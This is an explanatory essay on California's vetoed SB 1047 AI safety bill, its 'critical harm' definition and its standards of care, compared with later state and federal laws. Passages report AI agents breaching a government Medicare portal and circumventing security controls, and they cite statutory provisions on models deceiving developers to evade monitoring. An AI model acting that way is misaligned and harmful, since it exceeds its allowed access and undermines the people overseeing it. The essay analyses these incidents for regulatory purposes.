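# Proof of safety before release versus reasonable care in AI regulation: California's SB 1047 and its definition of serious harm

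## The California bill and the two standards

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by people using very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models or by the models acting on their own. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. Its drafts are still worth reading because they differ on what a company must do about the safety of its model, which any law of this kind has to settle. The bill at first came close to requiring a company to show that its model was safe before releasing it, but the final version required the company to take the care a reasonable company would take.

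### One unclear test result

A company that has just trained a large model might test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon and get unclear results. The model might explain some laboratory steps better than a textbook and get others wrong. Nobody at the company would know what a trained biologist could get from the model with a month of work and the right software connected to it.

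Under a rule of proof before release, that uncertainty counts against the company. It may not release the model until it has enough evidence to rule out the danger to the degree of confidence the law sets. A company that ran every known test and still could not tell whether the model was dangerous would be barred from releasing it, just as if it had run no tests.

Under reasonable care, a company must act as a sensible developer would with these results. That might mean testing further, bringing in outside biologists, blocking questions about dangerous pathogens, or restricting who can use the model. A company that has done this may release a model it is still unsure about, as long as the remaining risk is not unreasonable. A risk is unreasonable if the benefits and the cost of reducing it do not justify it. If an attack follows anyway, that does not by itself show that the company broke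 the rule.

Reasonable care can also mean holding a model back. If the tests had shown that novices could build a working weapon with the model's help, no reasonable developer would have released it without safeguards that prevented this, so both standards would have ruled out releasing it without them. The two standards differ when the test results are unclear.

### The terms

"Frontier model" is the informal name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Early drafts of SB 1047 defined "developer" loosely enough to include anyone who owned a model or had responsibility for it. The enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)), limits the term to a person or company that carries out a model's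 initial training or retrains an existing model on a very large scale.

A post-training modification is any change to a model's abilities after training, and the enrolled bill lists several kinds: fine-tuning (further training on new data), giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. According to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, a determined person could at the time strip the safeguards from a leading openly downloadable model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Such modifications make the imaginary company's problem harder under either standard, because the danger may come from a version that somebody else makes after the company has tested its own.

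The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In an ordinary lawsuit the side that sues carries it, but a requirement to prove safety before release puts it on the developer. Some advocates wanted developers to carry it for AI in general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill for lawmakers, quotes the advocacy group TechEquity as saying that developers, vendors and deployers must bear the burden of demonstrating that their tools do no harm. Under the enrolled bill, the state's Attorney General would have brought the lawsuits, so a court unsure whether a developer had been careful would ordinarily have had to find for the developer.

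A standard of care is the level of caution that the law expects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, notes that existing California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, similarly described reasonable care for AI developers as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the developer's situation.

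Regulation before harm sets duties that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as a duty to test a model before release. Liability after harm makes somebody pay once damage has occurred. Reasonable care is most familiar from liability, where courts use it to decide who pays for accidents, but SB 1047 used it in duties that applied before any harm. In its final form, the bill still required a developer to write a safety and security protocol (a plan for managing severe risks) before training began, and to assess the model before releasing it. Reasonable care was the standard for how well the developer had to do much of this work. The bill also banned outright the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

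Brookings judged that existing accident law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill mostly spelled out what that meant for the largest models. This is fair about the level of caution required, but SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish a safety plan and to hire an auditor every year, which general accident law does not.

### Which models the bill covered

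Most AI companies would have had no duties under the bill as developers. The enrolled text applied to "covered models". A newly trained model qualified only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power alone cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

The bill defines a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. A real cluster of this size would take longer because it would run below its theoretical maximum.

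At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so a model reaches both thresholds at the same point. If computing gets cheaper than that, the cost threshold determines whether the bill applies. At half the price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Lawmakers intended this effect. The text of 8 April (the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024)) had no cost condition, and it also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. In June, lawmakers dropped the performance test and added the $100 million threshold. Brookings explains that smaller companies would otherwise have come under the bill as computing became cheaper.

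Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million, would also have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the bill fixed the dollar thresholds, adjusting them only for inflation.

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to apply. By that estimate, the bill covered only models that did not exist yet. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that the GPT-4 generation could cause the kind of harm the bill addressed. A company with a model of that size and an unclear biological test result would have had no obligations under SB 1047, whichever standard the bill contained.

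### From February to August 2024

The wording of the standard changed several times on the way to passage.

| Date in 2024 | Event | What the developer had to do or show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has a hazardous capability |
| 5 June | Amendment in the Assembly | "Provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no such capability |
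| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee hearing, with further amendments | Give reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| 15 August | Wiener's amendments after talks with industry and others | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses such a risk |
| 28 and 29 August | Final votes in both houses | Reasonable care |

The February wording comes closest to requiring proof of safety before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, an entry in a database of technology laws, records it as part of the bill from the first day. The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to help cause harm on the scale of a mass-casualty weapon. A developer could certify a "positive safety determination" if it could rule out that capability, with a margin for safety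 and an allowance for later modifications. Under the April text, a developer that could not make this determination could still release the model if it put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained, so even then the bill was not a pure rule of proof before release.

"Reasonable assurance" was a weaker standard than "reasonably exclude", though it is hard to say how much weaker. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines the phrase only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which leaves open how far below practical certainty it can fall. The April text had already used "reasonable assurance" for the developer's safety protocol, but required the developer to "reasonably exclude" danger for the safety finding.

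The August amendments replaced assurance with care throughout the bill. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. TechCrunch traced many of the August changes to suggestions from the AI company Anthropic, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. A smaller edit that month changed the ban on release. The ban had applied where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable the harm, and the final text has "will cause or materially enable", according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The newer wording is more about what is likely to happen in practice, with the safeguards on, than about what the model could do in the hands of the worst users.

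The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, before the Assembly amended it. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Opposition in the Senate had grown as the bill became milder. The bill reached the governor on 9 September.

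### "Serious harm" and the bill's own term

The enrolled text of SB 1047 defines "critical harm", which means, in short, mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage caused in certain listed ways, or something comparably grave. People often paraphrase the term as "serious harm" or "severe harm", but "serious harm" in ordinary speech includes a broken leg or a ruined business, both far below the bill's threshold.

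Loose wording can obscure the standard a bill sets as well as the harm it covers. On the day of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the bill required companies "to make sure their technology doesn't cause major harm". By then the text had required reasonable care for about a week. A duty to make sure that harm doesn't happen is much stricter, and a reader of that sentence would have pictured something like the February bill.

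### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main objections in his message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). First, he argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse. The agency's power to adjust the operation counts would not have answered this objection, because the $100 million floor would have remained.

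Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people use a model. It treated a system in a high-risk setting, or one handling sensitive data, the same as a system doing something trivial. His third objection was that the bill was not grounded in an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Newsom does not include the legal standard among these reasons, and the words "reasonable care" and "reasonable assurance" appear nowhere in his veto message. He comes closest when he complains that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performs them, but in context he is objecting to where the standards applied. All three objections would apply equally to the February and August texts. He may have had views on the standard that he left out, but the message is not evidence that he found reasonable care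 too strict or too weak.

Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that developers' safety protocols "must be adopted".

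## What SB 1047 counted as serious harm

Whether SB 1047 required proof of safety or reasonable care, a company would have needed to know what the bill meant by "critical harm" before planning its tests. Section 22602(g) of the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines the term by listing four kinds of harm and three exceptions. A covered model, or a copy or altered version of one, must have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it, so even a severe disaster would not have counted if it involved only smaller models.

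### The four kinds of harm

The list begins with the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. Financial damage alone does not meet this clause, so it is narrower than it looks. Suppose a terrorist followed a model's advice and spread radioactive dust over a business district. If the clean-up cost $3 billion but nobody fell ill, the weapons clause would not have covered the attack.

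To count as serious harm, a cyberattack must cause either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The target must be critical infrastructure, and the model must either carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it. A model would not meet that last condition by explaining in general terms how hackers get into power companies, or by writing convincing emails for hackers who did everything else themselves. The bill defines critical infrastructure as anything whose loss would be debilitating for security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". A data centre in Nevada could therefore qualify if California's hospitals depended on it, but a power grid in Europe generally could not.

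The clause on autonomous conduct uses the same two measures, mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The model must have acted with limited human oversight and done something that would be a crime if a human had done it. Only crimes in California's Penal Code that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence count, along with soliciting or assisting them. A court might therefore have been able to decide whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime, without deciding whether a computer program can intend anything. That would be easy if the model emptied bank accounts with stolen passwords, but harder if it did damage while following an innocent instruction, because the court would have to decide what the imagined person knew and wanted. A trading program that lost $600 million on bad bets would probably fall outside the clause, since making bad bets is not a crime.

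The list ends with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security that are comparably severe. It would probably have covered the radioactive dust, and perhaps an attack on the European power grid. Coverage of a purely financial loss is more doubtful, because the harm must be to public safety and security.

The weapons clause depends entirely on the phrase "mass casualties", which is not among the bill's fifteen definitions. Casualties ordinarily include the injured as well as the dead, and the bill sets no minimum number. That gap might not have mattered much before a model's release, since a developer can rarely tell whether a biological attack would kill 15 people or 1,500, but it would have mattered a great deal in a lawsuit over an attack that killed 15.

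### What the definition excluded

Harm does not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. The August 2024 amendments added the phrase "ordinary person". Calvin explained that the exclusion would no longer cover information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills. "Accessible" is an awkward word for this, because anyone can download an obscure virology paper, but few can understand it. Calvin's explanation works only if "accessible" means that people can use the information, not just obtain it.

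The other source could be anything except a covered model or a derivative of one. Oddly, this meant a developer could have argued that instructions were already public because a small, free AI model gave out the same ones, but not because another developer's covered model did.

The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause that harm. If a gang shut down hospitals with ransomware and used a chatbot only to translate the ransomware's menus into Spanish, the harm would not have counted against the chatbot's developer.

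Under the remaining exclusion, harm counts only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled it. Storage is presumably listed because a company with poor security could enable an attack with a stolen model it had never released. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer did not materially enable the harm. Calvin presented this as the ordinary rule of accident law, which the bill had never meant to change. The exclusion would rarely have excused a developer, because a covered model cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and few criminals could have started from scratch as easily. Some, though, might have found another company's open model just as useful.

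### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The March 2024 version of the bill contained the words "critical harm", but its main term was "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had such a capability if people could use it to enable one of four harms, and if that harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The four harms were close to the final list, but the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous crime defined harm only by monetary damage. An attack on a water system that killed hundreds of people and did $50 million of damage would have qualified only under the catch-all clause. The final bill added mass casualties to both clauses.

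The March definition compared how hard it would be to cause a harm with a model and without one. If a trained microbiologist could make a dangerous pathogen in six months alone and in five with a model's help, the model is useful, but the task is not significantly harder without it. If an untrained person could never make the pathogen alone but could do so in a year with the model, the model has a hazardous capability, even if no such person ever uses it.

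A capability also counted if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens would have made little difference under this definition if an expert could undo the training, because the model would still have the underlying ability.

The final bill treats critical harm as an event in the world and addresses the risk that it will happen. The harm must be "caused or materially enabled" by a model, but the bill defines neither verb. "Enabled" covers the model's role in most of these scenarios, where a human attacker does the harm and the model only helps. "Materially" rules out trivial help. The final text has no general rule for whether help counts if it only made an attack somewhat faster, cheaper or more likely to work. The March wording had one, based on how much harder the harm would be to cause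 without the model. The exclusion for public information restores part of that comparison, but it doesn't apply to things the model does itself.

The bill's change of focus from capability to risk made it harder to demand proof of safety. A capability is a property of the model, so a developer can at least try to rule it out in a laboratory. Whether critical harm occurs also depends on who gets hold of the model, what safeguards they meet and what else they could have used. A developer can estimate and reduce the likelihood of such harm, but can't rule it out with laboratory tests. This change came two months before the switch to reasonable care, so the bill had already moved some way towards the milder standard.

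The bill would still have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It would have banned release only if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, so a developer could have released a model with that capability if safeguards reduced the risk enough.

### Safety incidents

Under the bill, an "artificial intelligence safety incident" is an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An incident can occur when a model acts on its own without a user's request, its weights are stolen or escape, important controls fail, or somebody uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm. The developer would have had 72 hours to report such an incident to the Attorney General.

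The word "increases" causes a problem because a model that breaks out of its limits without doing damage mostly reveals a danger that already existed. A developer could have argued that revealing a risk does not increase it. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, avoided this by counting an event if it provides "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk.

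### The definition applied to cases

SB 1047 never became law, so no court has interpreted it. The readings below are based only on the bill's text and assume that the AI in each case was a covered model or derived from one.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The hackers had prepared for months, and one step was hijacking an AI tool. The sum is more than twelve times the bill's $500 million threshold, so whether the theft would count as serious harm depends on the bill's other criteria.

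The cyberattack clause would apply only if Binance were critical infrastructure, and it is hard to believe that losing one cryptocurrency exchange would debilitate California. The clause on autonomous conduct fits better in one way, because theft is a crime of intent and the victim need not be infrastructure. But the model must have acted with limited human oversight, and the hackers were presumably steering it. The bill does not specify whose oversight matters, and Binance had no useful oversight of the tool.

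Another question is whether the AI tool materially enabled the theft. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the tool, one of Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI. But one step can be decisive. The hijacked tool materially enabled the theft if it gave the hackers access they could not have got otherwise, but probably didn't if a stolen password would have worked as well. Based on public information, the theft looks more like a very large crime in which AI played a part than a critical harm, but a detailed account of what the tool did could change that.

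The breach of an Australian government Medicare portal in June 2026 was not a critical harm under SB 1047's definition. The breach was carried out by an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites and running programs.) Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Minor effects fall well short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The breach could well have been a safety incident if nobody had requested it, though it is arguable whether it increased the risk of critical harm or only exposed it. OpenAI would then have had three days from learning of the breach to tell California's Attorney General. The Australian government did not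 hear of it until September.

Another incident that year was named after Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi described how hundreds of AI agents "coordinated, circumvented security controls and compromised third-party infrastructure". This resembles the conduct in the bill's autonomous-conduct clause, since breaking into other people's computers can be a crime, but it lacks the scale. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's observation that none of the agent incidents disclosed that summer seemed to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. SB 1047's threshold was $500 million, so the observation does not quite rule out a critical harm, but the incident looks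 like only a failure of controls.

In the last case, which is hypothetical, a person with no scientific training wants to make a biological weapon. The model finds forty specialist virology papers, identifies which of their contradictory results are reliable, and turns them into a plan that a beginner can follow. The person carries it out, and three hundred people die.

This is a critical harm under the weapons clause. The exclusion for public information does not apply because, although every paper was public, an ordinary person could not have assembled the plan from them. Calvin gives the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers as an example of what the August wording was meant to cover. If the attacker had been a virologist who already knew all forty papers, the exclusion would still not apply, because it depends on what an ordinary person could find. The developer's defence would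 instead be that the model did not materially enable an attack the virologist could have carried out without it.

Under the March definition, a model that could do this for a beginner had a hazardous capability from the day its training ended, whether or not anyone had died and regardless of the actual attacker's expertise.

### The thresholds in later laws and bills

After SB 1047, lawmakers mostly replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and "mass casualties" with a number of people. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced its text. The new version is in a New York State Assembly bill (2026), and an identical Senate bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).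 Illinois followed on 6 July, when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has sponsors from both parties. It went to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated its own draft in Congress. The table's details of that draft come from Politico's report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it.

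| Law or bill | Status | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | How the harm must come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, but not for the weapons clause | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; anything comparably grave |
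| SB 53 (California) | Law, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with one of the same weapons; autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; model evades control |
| RAISE Act (New York), first text | Enacted 2025, since replaced | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | One of the same weapons; autonomous crime |
| RAISE Act, amended | Law, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
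| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | Introduced, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, not counting lost share value | Close to SB 53, but the weapons include cyber weapons and the help must not be publicly available |
| Anthropic's draft (federal) | Reported October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapon; model evades its developer's controls; cyberattack |

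The three state laws now set the same threshold in nearly the same words. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, thinks the states coordinated deliberately. The law firm Cooley's note *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York's figures changed to match California's.

Summaries of these definitions often contain slight errors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as 50 or more people, but the statute says more than 50. It also lists deaths, help with weapons and autonomous crime as though any one of them were enough. The statute requires a harm to meet one of the two size thresholds and to come about in one of the listed ways. For Anthropic's draft, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the threshold as "killing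 or injuring more than 50 people". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and Politico both say the injuries must be serious, which would exclude minor ones.

SB 1047 set the lower threshold for financial damage. It also did not require the harm to come from one event, and its cyberattack clause expressly covered a series of attacks. The three state laws in force require the deaths or losses to arise "from a single incident". If an AI stole $20 million from each of a hundred banks, the losses would total $2 billion, but under those laws a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident that fell far below the threshold.

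The other large difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is in how they treat human hackers who use a model. SB 1047 covered a model that gave people precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so a gang that directs a model through every stage of an attack on the power grid seems to fall outside it. The Binance theft probably would too, unless a tool that hackers have hijacked counts as having evaded its user's control, which would be a strained reading. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap by treating help with a cyber weapon like help with a biological one.

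SB 53 also changed the exclusion for public information. It now applies if the same information is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source that is not a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model of any size), so a developer can no longer rely on the information being available from a small chatbot. The new wording also drops the reference to an ordinary person. If one published paper contained a complete plan that only virologists could follow, and a model repeated it in much the same form, SB 53 would exclude the harm and SB 1047 probably would not. The beginner's plan from forty scattered papers should count under both, because nothing in a substantially similar form existed before the model wrote it.

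New York's first text had a much stricter rule on causation. Harm done by a person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Read literally, "probable consequence" would have excluded most terrorism. A developer may foresee that someone might use its model in an attack, but an attack will seldom be a probable result of any given release. The amended law follows SB 53, which requires only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage.

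SB 53 also defined incidents more narrowly than SB 1047. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" involving stolen weights or a loss of control must have caused death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would therefore not qualify unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way, although it was arguably an incident under SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement, so that any loss of control of a frontier model counts.

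### Are the thresholds too high, arbitrary or open-ended?

After Politico reported on Anthropic's draft, critics complained that it let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable and put a price on human life, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The same objection to SB 1047 would be mistaken. The bill's threshold defined which harms called for special duties, and the bill expressly left every other law in place. A developer whose model killed ten people could still have faced an ordinary lawsuit. The special duties concerned the risk of critical harm and applied before release, so they did not depend on mass casualties occurring first.

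The complaint is fairer when the same kind of threshold limits what anyone else can do. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only when the risk of such a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent, and it would bar other federal agencies from intervening. Under that law, a model likely to kill thirty people could stay on the market. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further and would have shielded developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic backed a rival bill, according to Fortune (2026). In SB 3444, the threshold marks where the developer's responsibility ends, which is close to the opposite of its purpose in SB 1047.

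A more practical worry about high thresholds is that actual incidents so far have been smaller. TechCrunch, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, said the dangers in Anthropic's draft were "a little bit far afield" from the hacking by AI agents that had worried the industry in 2026. None of the agent incidents above clearly reached even SB 1047's lower figure. But a law about catastrophes can still collect warnings of them, which is the purpose of defining safety incidents. The definitions in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act serve that purpose better than the one in SB 53, which leaves out most warnings in which nobody was hurt.

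The numbers are arbitrary in that nobody derived them from anything. An early California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and a later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. The threshold of $1 billion in damage stayed the same. If the two thresholds were meant to be equally bad, the implied value of each death or serious injury rose from about $10 million to about $20 million, but probably nobody intended them to be equivalent.

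Any fixed number is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer can plan around one, which it could not do with "mass casualties". The exact figure matters more for some harms than for others. An attack with a contagious disease may fail completely or kill far more than a hundred people, so a limit of 50 deaths is nearly the same as a limit of 100 for a company deciding what to test. Financial losses come in every size, so raising the limit from $500 million to $1 billion would exclude many plausible cyberattacks.

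Among the texts in the table, only SB 1047 is open to the objection that its definition is open-ended, because it includes a catch-all for comparably grave harms. A developer cannot design a test for a harm that nobody has named. Courts usually interpret such phrases in light of the specific items listed before them, which would have kept the catch-all from covering harms such as misinformation or lost jobs. Without the catch-all, a radiological attack that ruined a city centre but killed nobody would not have counted. The later drafters still chose closed lists, which are easier to follow but become outdated more easily. Ten months after SB 53 became law, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were already adding cyber weapons.

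## What it means to prove a model safe before release

A developer that has to prove its model safe must know what "safe" means. It can mean that the model could never cause serious harm, or only that the chance of such harm is low enough to accept. When the developer carries the burden of proof, a critic can defeat its claim by refuting it, or just by showing that the evidence is insufficient.

### Four claims of safety

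The strictest safety claim is that a model cannot cause serious harm. A single counterexample would disprove it, such as the model explaining to one tester how to build a working weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists "total inability to cause a catastrophe" as one of four kinds of argument for a model's safety. The argument is easy to make for a model that can barely write a paragraph. For a powerful general-purpose model, the developer would have to account for every user, every request and every later modification. No version of SB 1047 required developers to prove that a model could not cause serious harm.

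A developer trying to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger may ignore far-fetched routes to harm, but not credible ones. Suppose another company finds that a similar model becomes much better at planning pathogen experiments when connected to laboratory software. A developer that tested its own model without such software can no longer reasonably exclude the danger, even though nobody has shown that its model has the same ability.

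Reasonable assurance requires the developer to have good grounds for believing that the danger is absent, but it allows some doubt. The other company's discovery would count against the developer without settling the matter, because the developer might have strong evidence that its own model fails at much simpler steps. A critic would have to show that the evidence as a whole does not justify the developer's confidence. The critic might point out, for example, that the model refused every question about pathogens and nobody checked whether it knew the answers.

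A law can also set a numerical limit and require the developer to show that the risk is below it. Proof that the model can help someone make a weapon would not by itself show that the risk is above the limit, because few people might try and safeguards might stop them. The developer would not meet the requirement if the estimated risk were above the limit, or if the estimate were so uncertain that the true risk could easily be above it. A limit of one in ten would be far more lenient than reasonable assurance, but a limit of one in a million would probably be stricter.

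The company with the unclear biological test result could neither show that its model is incapable of serious harm nor reasonably exclude the possibility of such harm. It might have reasonable assurance if its other evidence was good. Whether it met a numerical limit would depend on the limit and on how well anyone could estimate the risk.

### The positive safety determination

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, used the "reasonably exclude" standard for its positive safety determination. The 20 March version kept the procedure and added a rule for honest mistakes.

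Before training a model, the developer had to determine whether it could already make the finding. Because the planned model could not yet be tested, the developer could compare it with an existing one. The planned model qualified if it would score lower than the existing model on all the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance). The existing model had to be either one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a positive safety determination. By April, the bill also required that the planned model have no greater general capability than the existing one.

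This shortcut meant that only companies building the most capable models would have needed to make a safety case from scratch. But read literally, the bill denied the shortcut to a planned model that was slightly better on one mathematics benchmark, even if it was weaker at almost everything else. The bill also left open what would happen to the weaker models if the finding for the stronger one turned out to be wrong.

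The developer also had to leave a margin for safety by ruling out both that the model had a hazardous capability and that it "may come close" to having one. Suppose experts decided that a model was hazardous once it could guide a beginner through eight of the ten steps in making a pathogen. A model that managed seven would also fail, because a slightly better test or a more patient user might have got it to eight. The bill let the developer decide how wide the margin should be, but the developer had to explain in its safety and security protocol how its tests allowed for one.

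The requirement to allow for post-training modifications was probably harder to meet, because the February and March versions set no limit on how much extra training this covered. Under the 5 June version, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original counted as a new model, not a derivative.

The Assembly privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety even across modifications within a later limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit was 30 percent of the amount that brought a new model under the bill. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, so 200,000 tokens is about one part in 65 million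 of its original training data.

A developer that could make the finding before training had to send a certification to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created. The developer had to state the basis for the finding in the certification, under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime.

Under the bill, the developer judged its own proof and could rely on the finding without the division's approval, though the Attorney General could challenge it in court. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, complained that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", in a passage quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The institute wanted independent audits or audits by the division.

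A developer that could not make the finding before training had to test the finished model and try again. Its protocol had to specify in advance which tests and results would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Setting the passing results beforehand makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad score.

If the model passed, the developer had to send the division its methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after the model went into commercial, public or widespread use. The state could therefore have received the proof of safety up to a month after the model's release.

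The March version protected a developer that erred in good faith in the determination it made before training, for example because the model turned out to be more capable than expected. The developer had to report the error within 30 days of the end of training and stop operating the model until it met the duties for models without a determination. A developer that discovered the error after those 30 days was not protected.

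Without that protection, the outcome depended on whether the determination was unreasonable. It was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, the developer of a comparable model or certain official and standards bodies had identified it. The bill did not require the other developer to have published its discovery, so a company could in theory have been at fault for missing a risk that only a competitor knew about.

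A careful developer could have relied on a false finding. If nobody had yet identified the danger, the finding was not unreasonable under this rule, even though the model had a hazardous capability. A careless developer whose finding happened to be correct was also protected, because its carelessness had not led to an inaccurate finding. Proof under the bill depended on what the developer could justify at the time and did not guarantee that the model was harmless.

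Opponents thought the procedure was impossible to follow. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it without a positive determination. The Senate committee replied that this misread the bill, which required developers to assess whether they could make a positive determination but let them train the model even if they could not. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make one before training.

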